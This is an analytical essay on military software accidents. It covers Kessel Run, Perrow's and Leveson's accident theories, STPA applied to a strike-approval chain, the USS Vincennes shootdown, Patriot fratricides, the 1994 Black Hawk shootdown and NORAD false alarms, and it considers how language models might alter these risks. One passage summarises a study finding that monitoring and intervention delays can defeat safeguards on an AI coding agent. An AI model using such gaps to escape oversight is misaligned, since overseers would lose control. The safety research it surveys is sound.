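Ding's success story comes from August 2021, when the Taliban took over Afghanistan and American and allied forces flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had worked in short cycles with users to build the tool that planned arrival and departure slots. As flights increased, the tool began to have trouble loading. Within 12 hours the team had made several repairs, which it tried in a test environment while liaison officers passed on what the planners needed. The program that Kessel Run replaced had begun in 2006 and still barely involved its users ten years later.

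Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that the stakes were lower than in the three accidents. The likely mishap was an aircraft taking off without a tanker to refuel it, then having to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. Ding also doubts that continuous changes would suit nuclear command and control. The tool did break down, so the case is better evidence of quick recovery than of fewer faults, though quick recovery still matters because tightly coupled systems usually lack it.

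### Accidents in which nothing fails

Perrow's system accidents start with several failures, but Leveson points out that accidents also happen when every part works as its designers specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who, during a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way. Engineers had programmed the software to substitute a better-placed missile in such cases, so it fired a live one.

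More reliable parts would not have helped that pilot. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) also objects that Perrow rated whole industries, although designs within an industry differ, and that he treated redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, separate two parts, or add an interlock that blocks an action until a condition is met, and these measures often make a system simpler. The paper notes that nuclear weapons, which Perrow classed as complex and tightly coupled, had not detonated by accident in more than 60 years.

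Leveson and colleagues agree with much of Perrow's argument. They accept that complex systems are likely to have more accidents, and they credit him with identifying complexity and coupling as features of risky designs. But they object that he treated these features as inevitable, when engineers can mostly choose them.

In Leveson's theory, safety depends on constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, which are enforced by controllers. A controller can be a person, a program, a manager or a regulator. Each one acts on a process model, its understanding of the thing it controls, and needs feedback to keep that understanding accurate. Many accidents happen when the process model is wrong. Leveson and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to tell customers which operating conditions their safety analysis assumed. The Patriot office's warning left out the one number the crews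 needed, so Dhahran fits Leveson's theory at least as well as Ding's.

### Analyzing one approval

Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, list the ways each control action could be unsafe, and work out why those unsafe actions might occur. STPA could be applied, for example, to the reviewers in the illustrative chain, with their 1,000 nominations a day.

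The losses include dead civilians, dead friendly troops and an enemy launcher that gets away. One hazard is that a nomination for a protected or misidentified object goes forward to attack, and the matching constraint is that no such nomination may go forward. The reviewer is the controller, approval is the control action, and a language model's summary provides most of the feedback. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

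| What goes wrong with the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| The reviewer doesn't give it | A correctly identified launcher sits in the queue and fires on friendly troops |
| The reviewer gives it | The building is a clinic |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The reviewer approves before the morning's drone footage arrives |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The approval still stands two days later, after a family has moved in |

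Next, the analysts ask why a reviewer would approve the clinic. The summary may have left out a report about patients, or the reviewer may have skimmed past it. An updated record may have arrived an hour late, or the screen may have no field showing when anyone last checked how the building was used. The reviewer's rule could also be at fault. For example, it might allow approval whenever two sources agree, even if both come from the same model. A reviewer might also correctly reject the clinic, but the rejection might never reach the software that has already passed the nomination on.

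Each explanation suggests a requirement. Approvals should expire, a rejection should block the next step, and reviewers should open at least one original report. If opening a report stretches each review to ten minutes, twenty reviewers can handle 120 nominations an hour. When half the day's nominations arrive within two hours, at 250 an hour, 260 are still waiting when the rush ends, and the last of them waits a little over two hours. That delay is acceptable if the target is a warehouse, but not if it is a launcher about to fire. Analysts can use STPA to identify the check, but staff can carry it out only if the chain has enough slack, which is Perrow's concern.

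Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. They are judging their own method, and they refer readers to workshops on it at MIT. However, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to machine-learning software, describes the process as labor-intensive and dependent on experts. Leveson and Thomas also say that the four types of unsafe action are provably complete. That may be true, but no proof covers the circumstances that make an action unsafe, so an analyst can still overlook one, such as a family moving in.

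Some protections work even against causes that nobody foresaw. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of lifeboats, which shipbuilders can provide without predicting every way a ship might sink. Similarly, an approval that expires after six hours limits the harm from any outdated fact.

### STPA and language models

Several 2026 papers applied STPA to language models, but in office and software work rather than weapons. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) considered an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, the assistant moves a work meeting and, in the email explaining the change, reveals that the user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. They used STPA to derive a requirement that emails omit private details, then turned it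 into rules about which data may reach which tool. A program separate from the model would enforce the rules. In a formal model of this design, an automated search found leaks only when the rules were absent.

That is stronger assurance than asking the language model to be careful, but the search covered only sequences of limited length, and the rules work only if the data are labeled correctly. The assistant was also deliberately limited in scope. Doshi and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their wide scope makes precise safety requirements hard to state. If so, STPA will help least with general-purpose models, which need it most, unless the integrator first restricts what they may do.

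*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Carlucci and colleagues found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid safeguard ineffective, which is close to what Perrow meant by tight coupling. They warn that other analysts would plausibly map the system differently and find different hazards. Public documents also lacked the information needed to finish the analysis, and a military that buys a model from a secretive supplier could face the same problem.

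*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a language-model tool that helps with safety analysis. The hazards it identified included that the tool might silently attribute two results to different versions of the model, and that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system.

### A ready-made model that keeps changing

If a military buys a commercial language model that the supplier updates every few weeks, the updates largely resolve Ding's complaint about slow fixes. The interface could improve too, if the integrator builds it with the analysts who will use it. But military users have little say in training, when the supplier chooses what the model learns from and which answers to reward. If the model keeps misreading sergeants' rambling reports, the integrator can reword the model's instructions within hours, much as Kessel Run repaired its own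 code, but usually can't retrain the model. Ding notes that commercial firms have more experience with iterative development, but that working operators' feedback into off-the-shelf products may cost too much. If this theory is right, fewer accidents should come from bad screens and unpatched bugs, and more from model weaknesses that users had reported but only the supplier could fix.

Leveson's theory makes frequent updates look more dangerous. A reviewer who has learned that the model muddles dates but gets place names right will check the dates. If an update reverses those strengths, the reviewer keeps checking the wrong thing. The Patriot crews had to shut down for an hour or two to install each update, which made the change hard to miss. A supplier can change a model that runs on remote servers without the reviewer noticing. Leveson's theory therefore predicts accidents soon after updates,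 particularly if nobody tells the reviewers what changed. It also predicts that the risk will fall if someone has the authority to delay an update until analysts have repeated the hazard analysis.

In Perrow's theory, where the model came from matters less. Accidents should become more likely as a headquarters connects the model to more systems and leaves less time between steps, even if the supplier listens to users and the staff follow every rule.

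### Telling the theories apart

Ding looks for accidents that came from a known weakness in the software's development that had not made the system more complex and that more training could not have cured. Dhahran fits the training condition poorly, since one sentence of instruction might have been enough. Judging accidents after the fact is also as unreliable here as it is for Perrow's theory, because most large programs have some neglected complaint in their history and an investigator can describe almost any accident as inadequate control.

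The comparison of near misses across headquarters could test Leveson's theory as well as Perrow's. All the headquarters would need to use the same model version and interface, so that differences in development couldn't explain the results. The results would favor Perrow's theory if near misses rose with complexity and coupling even where staff enforced the same constraints, and Leveson's if near misses depended mainly on how well staff enforced the constraints.

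Analysts could also complete an STPA and seal the analysis before the model goes into use. An accident that followed a path in the analysis, through a constraint nobody had enforced, would support Leveson. If staff had enforced every constraint and an accident still happened through a combination missing from the analysis, that would support Perrow.

A dated log of operators' complaints would help test Ding's theory. If the theory is right, the log should show that most near misses involved faults that operators had already reported or readily pointed out when asked. Near misses should also fall when software engineers start working alongside the operators, if connections and staffing stay the same.

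A military could also compare near misses before and after updates. A drop after updates that repair reported faults would favor Ding, while a jump after unannounced updates, but not after announced ones, would favor Leveson. The military would need the date of every update, including those its supplier did not announce.

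## Accident investigation: the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. People still disagree about the cause, although few accidents involving military software have left better evidence. The ship's computers recorded the airliner's flight second by second, and investigators began interviewing the crew three days after the shootdown.

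The main record is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The Pentagon cut many passages before releasing it. Times below are Iranian local time, and miles are nautical miles.

### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf, where American warships were escorting tankers. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, the United States told its commanders more plainly that they didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

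On the morning of July 3, the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw Iranian gunboats approaching a merchant ship, and the Vincennes went north to investigate. At 9:45 its helicopter crew reported that one of the boats had fired at them. The two warships closed on the boats and opened fire at 10:13.

Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 10:17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Fogarty lists two scheduled departure times, 9:50 and 9:59, so the flight was either 27 or 18 minutes late. The Vincennes's radar detected the aircraft 47 miles away, heading toward the ship, and an operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy".

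The ship began broadcasting warnings at 10:19. At 10:20 the sailor in charge of identification reported a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the report spread over the internal voice circuits. In the same minute, a shell jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, the room from which the captain directs a battle.

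At 10:21 the Vincennes told headquarters in Bahrain that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The admiral there agreed but ordered another warning first. An officer in the combat information center jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgment.

The aircraft reached 20 miles at 10:22, but Rogers held fire, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. During the next minute and a half, he heard reports that it was descending and speeding up. He turned the firing key at about 10:24. The first missile hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship, while it was still climbing at 13,500 feet.

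### What Aegis did and what it showed

Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, connected the ship's radar, computers and missiles. It could track many aircraft at once and share the tracks with other ships over a data link called Link 11. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in his endorsement of Fogarty's findings that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one.

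Rogers sat in front of large displays that showed aircraft as symbols on a map, with lines for speed and direction. The displays could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to read a number on a smaller console. The airliner's airway was 20 miles wide, but one of the displays showed it as a single line. The airliner was well inside the airway, about 3.4 miles from the center, but Rogers took that distance as a sign that it might not be an airliner.

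Operators could also attach a short label to any symbol, and at 10:20 one of them typed "F-14". From then on, the display showed a crew member's interpretation alongside the radar's measurements.

| | Recorded data | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, with several people recalling 7,000 to 8,000 feet |
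| **Speed near launch** | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| **Transponder** | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| **Route** | Inside the assigned airway | Off the usual route and moving into an attack position |

Testimony from a third American warship, the frigate USS Sides, matched the recordings on altitude and transponder mode. The recordings are therefore almost certainly right, which leaves the question of how the Vincennes crew came to believe otherwise.

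### A code from the wrong aircraft

A transponder answers radio queries with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. Fogarty found that Flight 655 sent only Mode III codes.

The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on the screen as it left Bandar Abbas. The device that displayed transponder replies picked up only those from a chosen distance, and that distance stayed set near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Layers of air over the Gulf were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have replied, and its code would have seemed to come from the airliner.

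This is Fogarty's opinion, based on the recorded console actions, and it is the best supported of the proposed interactions. Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the code. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, called the explanation plausible but said nobody could verify the source.

The ship's main computer, which matched transponder replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply from this aircraft. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the captain's team informed, also remembered querying the aircraft again and getting only Mode III. The crew had run the right check but continued to label the aircraft an F-14 despite the result.

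This was a complex interaction in Perrow's sense because it linked a parked aircraft, the weather and a control setting, which had no obvious connection to one another. But it had a simple remedy. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into making the listening window follow the selected aircraft.

### The track number that moved

The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, but its system then adopted 4131, the number the Sides had assigned. The change is well documented, but the account of how it affected the crew's understanding is a later reconstruction.

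Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, drew partly on interviews with Rogers and argued that the crew had confused two aircraft. Roberts (1992) explains in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that, under this theory, the airliner's old track number, 4474, had been reassigned to a descending American A-6 attack plane. Crew members who looked up 4474 would have seen the A-6's falling altitude and thought it was the airliner's.

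Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. At 10:22 an operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. That speed is very close to the 445 knots the Vincennes reported for its supposed F-14, and much faster than the airliner. However, the system dropped the number forty seconds later, apparently before the most urgent reports of a descent began.

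Fogarty concluded that no track numbers were mixed up, but he ruled out only that two aircraft shared number 4131, and Dotterway's theory concerns 4474. A better objection, from a 1993 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, is that Rogers announced his intention to fire before the second aircraft appeared on his screen. A mix-up can't have caused that first decision, though it could have reinforced it. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, presents a mix-up as only one possible explanation, which seems about right.

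### Altitude without a trend

The consoles showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare the current reading with an earlier one from memory. *Machine Failing* quotes Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis. Jaffe had pushed for a trend indicator in the mid-1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it.

Fogarty thought it entirely possible that the tactical information coordinator had misread the console and confused altitude with range, which really was decreasing. The coordinator may also have called out only ranges, which others mistook for altitudes. Faulty memory may have contributed too. One operator recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

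The reports went to the captain's adviser on air warfare, who had the correct altitude on a console in front of him. He passed the reports on without looking at the console, and later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them." Crist wanted to censure him for this. Crowe objected, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

Crowe and Crist also disagreed about whether the error mattered. Crowe doubted that one more piece of information would have settled the question, while Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view fits the sequence of events better. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles but let the aircraft pass that point, so he evidently still had doubts. By Crowe's timing, he then fired within about half a minute of the first report of a descent.

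### Expecting an attack, with little time

Intelligence officers had warned of an Iranian attack over the July 4 weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and its fighters had flown during a battle with American ships in April. An Iranian patrol plane to the west could have been guiding an attack. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, and only two were airliners. Crews had therefore rarely challenged an aircraft that turned out to be civilian, even though more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area each week.

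Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator had become convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit, an effect he called "scenario fulfillment". The recordings can't confirm this psychological interpretation. Roberts quotes a medical team that examined the crew and found it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate consoles would share the same distortion. The quotation comes through Rogers's memoir, which isn't a neutral source. The finding also depends on the five having reached their views separately, but they were listening to the same voice circuits, and Crowe doubted that those who supported the coordinator had done so independently.

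The crew took the pilot's silence after the radio warnings as a further sign of hostility. The pilot was busy with the climb and probably wasn't monitoring the civilian distress frequency. Even if he was listening, he might not have known the ship was addressing him, because the warnings gave the aircraft's course and speed but not its transponder code. According to a Navy report cited in the U.S. Naval Institute article, only one warning, sent by the Sides about 40 seconds before launch, was unmistakably meant for the airliner.

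Rogers had known about the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he was directing a gun battle at the same time. At 380 knots, the airliner closed from 20 miles away to 10 in about 95 seconds. Fogarty's finding that time was very short rests on recorded data, and few people dispute it, but there is disagreement about who or what had made it so short.

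### What the Sides saw

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and received much the same picture over Link 11. Its captain, David Carlson, told the U.S. Naval Institute he judged that the aircraft was not a threat because it was climbing and slow, gave off no radar signals and was well within range of his missiles. He also knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship.

Carlson did not realize the aircraft was an airliner. He accepted the Vincennes's identification of it as an F-14 but disagreed about the danger. Some of his operators had recognized the transponder code as that of a regular pilgrim flight. They recalled telling the Sides's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it, and Carlson found out only after the missiles had hit. When he heard that the Vincennes planned to fire, he wondered what Rogers was doing, then decided that the crew of a ship with Aegis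 and an intelligence team must know something he didn't. He later said that he should have pushed for a second look.

*Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (Rochlin, 1990) overstates the similarity between the Vincennes and the Sides when it describes them as being in precisely the same circumstances. The aircraft was flying past the Sides but almost straight at the Vincennes, and the Vincennes, unlike the Sides, was firing at gunboats. Even so, the comparison shows that the available data could support the right judgment about the threat, and that a wrong label can persist on a second ship when its captain thinks the first ship has better information.

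### Stress, control, design or the captain?

Fogarty suspected that much of the blame lay with stress, which may have led crew members to fix on a single task and misread data without realizing it. He recommended no discipline. Crowe announced the findings that August, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Dotterway concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought.

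Rochlin rejected stress as an explanation on different grounds. Battle is always stressful, so a warship that can't identify an airliner under stress has failed as a system, even if its radar works perfectly. Rochlin distinguished control from management. In control, a crew relies on a model of what will happen and acts when events seem to match it. In management, people accept uncertainty and keep revising their picture, as an outfielder does while tracking a fly ball. He argued that Aegis had trained the Vincennes's crew for control. The tactical action officer on the aircraft carriers he had studied assembled information from many sources into one picture, but on the Vincennes that officer had become just another source, and the captain mainly decided whether to let the missile system fire.

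Rochlin's explanation accounts well for the adviser who passed on a report without checking it, but less well for Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles, which looks like management. Rochlin also inferred the crew's habits of mind largely from the investigation report and had never watched them at work.

Ding puts the decisive mistakes more than a decade before the shootdown. Jaffe told Ding that, under the Pentagon's software rules, RCA sent its specification to the Navy and got one meeting of a few hours in return. Congress's auditors found that the main test site was on land in New Jersey and could not fire missiles, and that crews in the tests could guess roughly when a threat would come and from where. The auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight did not shape the answers. Ding also notes that Fogarty's report refers to Rogers more than 70 times and never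 mentions RCA.

Jaffe recalled the argument over the trend indicator decades later, but Crowe had recommended much the same thing in 1988, asking the Navy to examine a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large displays. This supports Ding's claim that the display was poor, but not that users would have fixed it, since Jaffe had combat experience with similar systems and still lost the argument. A better display also might not have prevented the stray transponder reading.

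Other critics blamed Rogers. In 1989 Carlson wrote that officers in the Gulf had nicknamed the Vincennes "Robo Cruiser" for its aggressiveness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. The U.S. Naval Institute article adds that the ship entered Iranian waters at about 10:10 and received permission to fire at 10:11, before the gunboats turned toward it at 10:12. The ship's helicopter pilot admitted under oath to flying closer to the boats than the rules allowed. Rogers insisted that the ship had never been in Iranian waters, but the International Civil Aviation Organization used U.S. Navy navigation data to place it there.

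Carlson was in a public quarrel with Rogers, so his account of Rogers's character needs some caution, but the times and positions don't depend on his account. They suggest Rogers used up much of the slack before the airliner took off by chasing gunboats at high speed toward an airport that fighters shared with airliners. His superiors had also given him permission to fire on the boats. None of this explains why operators described a climbing aircraft as descending.

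Stress seems the weakest of these explanations, because it is present in almost any battle and doesn't explain why this crew made these particular errors. The others mostly fit together. Rogers's choices left little time, Aegis made it easy to attach a signal to the wrong aircraft and hard to see that an aircraft was climbing, and the shared voice circuits spread each mistake. Fogarty's recommendations support this reading, since he proposed changes to the displays, the transponder equipment and the adviser's duties.

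### Adding a language model: reasoning, not evidence

Suppose the Vincennes had carried a language model that summarized the tracks, operators' reports and intelligence warnings for Rogers in two sentences every few seconds. The analysis that follows is hypothetical.

The model would probably have corrected the altitude error. A summary of the recorded tracks could have shown that the aircraft had climbed from 7,000 to 12,000 feet in the past two minutes. Jaffe's trend indicator would have shown the climb more reliably, though, and could not have generated a false report of a descent, as a model might.

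A language model might have been more useful for gathering scattered doubts. One officer had said "possible COMAIR", the Sides's operators had recognized the code, the flight was on a printed schedule, and the second transponder query had found no military code. These came as speech, numbers and a list, which purpose-built software of the time could not easily have combined. But its summary might have left out a doubt that one officer voiced once and kept the "F-14" that people repeated for four minutes.

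The model might have repeated the transponder error, depending on its inputs. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data, which contained no military code. A model that also read the operators' reports would have found "F-14" on the display label, in the voice reports and in the messages to Bahrain, and might have treated one mistake as three pieces of evidence. If asked about track 4474, the model could have given an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. An alert whenever a track's number changed would have been a better safeguard.

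The model would not have moved the ship, made the pilot answer or slowed the airliner. Rogers might not have read the summaries while he was fighting the gunboats.

The model could also have added two links. Intelligence warnings about the holiday weekend would have been in the same input as the track data, and could have made the model more likely to describe an ambiguous aircraft as attacking. And if the Sides had used the same model, Carlson might have read that the aircraft was an attacking F-14 instead of looking at its altitude and speed himself.

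A navy could test some of this by replaying the recorded tracks to a model, with and without the intelligence warnings, and comparing the summaries it produces. It could not replay the whole morning because, as Roberts notes, the ship did not record its internal voice circuits. Testers would have to reconstruct the crew's reports from the memories of people who wrongly recalled that the aircraft was descending.

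## Other military accidents and near misses with purpose-built software

Purpose-built software has contributed to several other military accidents and to false alarms that could have ended far worse. None of the systems involved contained a general-purpose model, so these cases are the baseline for judging such models.

### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

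In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who had tested the Patriot's early interface, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile.

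In Iraq, most of the air traffic around Patriot missile batteries was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of real ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Crews ran the Patriot largely automatically and had learned to trust its software, which would have made sense under a heavy missile attack. Mode IV, a signal that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Weak links to other air defense units left crews with few ways to check what their own system showed.

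The software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defense. Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. This was supposed to give them a second look at a target before firing. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile homed in on the F-18.

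The F-18 case is the clearer system accident of the two, because a precaution helped cause it. The order that prepared the launchers also removed the last barrier to firing, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board thought the officer should still have aborted the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

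Hawley calls both shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense. This is a little odd, because Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper that, an Army investigator later said, predicted everything that happened. Hawley answers that specialists can predict the kinds of error people will make with automation, but not when or how often. The ignored warning supports Ding's view that the shootdowns were failures of procurement, though the standby order, which commanders had only just introduced, supports Perrow's theory.

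After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. This loosened the coupling, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came, but the rule was very risky because such missiles often arrive before a crew can get permission to fire.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carries the Aegis combat system as the Vincennes did, shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived.

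### The Black Hawks, 1994

The people involved in the next case had far more time than the Patriot crews. On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were flying low and slowly and posed no threat to the fighters. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reports that, according to officials, the rules for the area were meant to slow such encounters down so that headquarters could check.

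The fighters were helping to keep Iraqi aircraft away from Kurdish refugees. The crew of an AWACS, a radar plane that directs other aircraft, had been tracking the helicopters, but the signals faded when the helicopters flew into the mountains. As Leveson, Allen and Storey recount in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the computer kept moving the tracks forward at their last known speed but no longer showed the "H" that marked them as helicopters. One officer put an arrow on a colleague's screen to ask about the missing "H". The colleague didn't respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. The colleague later testified that the crew had dropped the symbol partly because commanders on the ground saw the same display and the crew didn't want to show them an inaccurate picture.

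When the F-15 pilots reported an unknown contact, the AWACS crew first said they had nothing there. After the second report, they confirmed the contact but didn't mention friendly helicopters. The fighters' electronic queries got no steady reply. Investigators attributed this to the helicopters using the wrong code, but GAO found that the fighters should have received a reply to some queries regardless of the code, and nobody has established why they didn't.

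Each pilot then made a single pass, too fast and too far away to see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. The Black Hawks were carrying extra fuel tanks that did not appear in any of the pilots' training pictures of Black Hawks. Asked to confirm the identification, the wingman answered "tally two", which the lead pilot took as a yes. The wingman later testified that it meant only "I see two helicopters."

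Several people could have stopped the attack. A commander aboard the AWACS had the authority to call it off, but the pilots never made the required report to that commander. Two experienced instructors were on board to help the new AWACS crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was napping. The F-15 squadron hadn't made the extra effort to get the helicopters' schedule, as an F-16 squadron had. Helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier that fighters kept locking their radars onto them.

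In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer and himself a victim of friendly fire, attributed the accident to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". For example, one AWACS controller was supposed to hand each aircraft over to another as it entered the no-fly zone. Helicopters usually stayed near the border, so handing them over twice was a nuisance, and crews stopped doing it. This was harmless until the day the helicopters flew deep into the zone and the controller responsible for that area didn't know about them.

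Leveson and colleagues accept the drift but dispute Snook's claim that the controllers communicated poorly because a broken terminal had forced them to sit apart. They reply that crews skipped the handover even when the two controllers sat side by side. Their explanation seems stronger, and it implies that a new terminal would not have ended the habit. Reviewers required to open an original report before approving a strike could drift into skipping that step in the same way, since on most days nothing bad happens to them when they do.

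### The USS John S. McCain, 2017

On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker in the busy Singapore Strait when its crew thought they had lost steering. The steering still worked, but they had accidentally transferred control of it to another console on the bridge. While they tried to get it back, the ship turned left into the tanker's path, and the collision killed ten sailors. Singapore's investigators, quoted by Marine Link, found that "a series of missteps" at the controls had made the ship turn faster. The captain of the Torrey Canyon had a similar problem fifty years earlier, when he turned a wheel that was still set to automatic.

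According to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, the crew could still have avoided the collision half a minute before it happened. But they didn't know the steering system well, several were severely fatigued, and some didn't know they were about to hit anything. The National Transportation Safety Board, in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, blamed the Navy's failure to oversee the ship effectively. Ding blames the way the Navy bought the controls. Both may be right, although the case is weaker evidence for Ding's view if better training and more sleep would have prevented the collision.

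### Three false alarms

Shortly before 9 a.m. on November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD and two other command centers showed a massive Soviet missile attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without him aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers and had somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists repeats that story in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

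A second set of sensors acted as a buffer. NORAD's staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Fairly calm relations with the Soviet Union also helped, because they led some officers to doubt the warning from the start.

How close the alarm came to reaching the president is uncertain. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. call reporting 250 missiles, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. According to Gates, Brzezinski was a minute away from waking President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributed the false alarm to exercise tapes. The Archive places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980. The hour fits the 1980 alarm better, while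 the tapes fit the 1979 one, so someone may have misremembered the two alarms as one.

The 1980 alarm was the one in which a faulty chip changed zeros to twos. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig reconstructs it from declassified documents, which don't entirely agree:

| Time | June 3, 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | A screen at Strategic Air Command, which runs the bombers, shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
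| 2:27 | Its duty controller orders crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | The same screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 2:37 | A Pentagon screen shows 200 |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a conference call |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a higher level |
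| 2:51 | A flying command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Independent sensors again showed, within about three minutes, that there was no attack. The conference call was also supposed to be a buffer, but upgrading it set off other procedures, including the takeoff in the Pacific. Senate investigators accepted that the duty officer had upgraded the call to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig finds this far too generous, and it is hard to see why ending a false alarm required upgrading the call. The bomber crews had started their engines, which they could at least reverse. They did so again when the fault returned on June 6, although by then everyone knew that the system was producing errors.

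Podvig concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little. The officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet they gave a good deal of weight to a screen of random numbers. Podvig asks what they would have done if the screen had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. They could still have called NORAD, but that might not have helped if NORAD didn't know how the system had produced the assessment. The chip's count also looked wrong because it jumped from 2 to 200 to 2,020, while a language model's false report might well stay consistent from one minute to the next.

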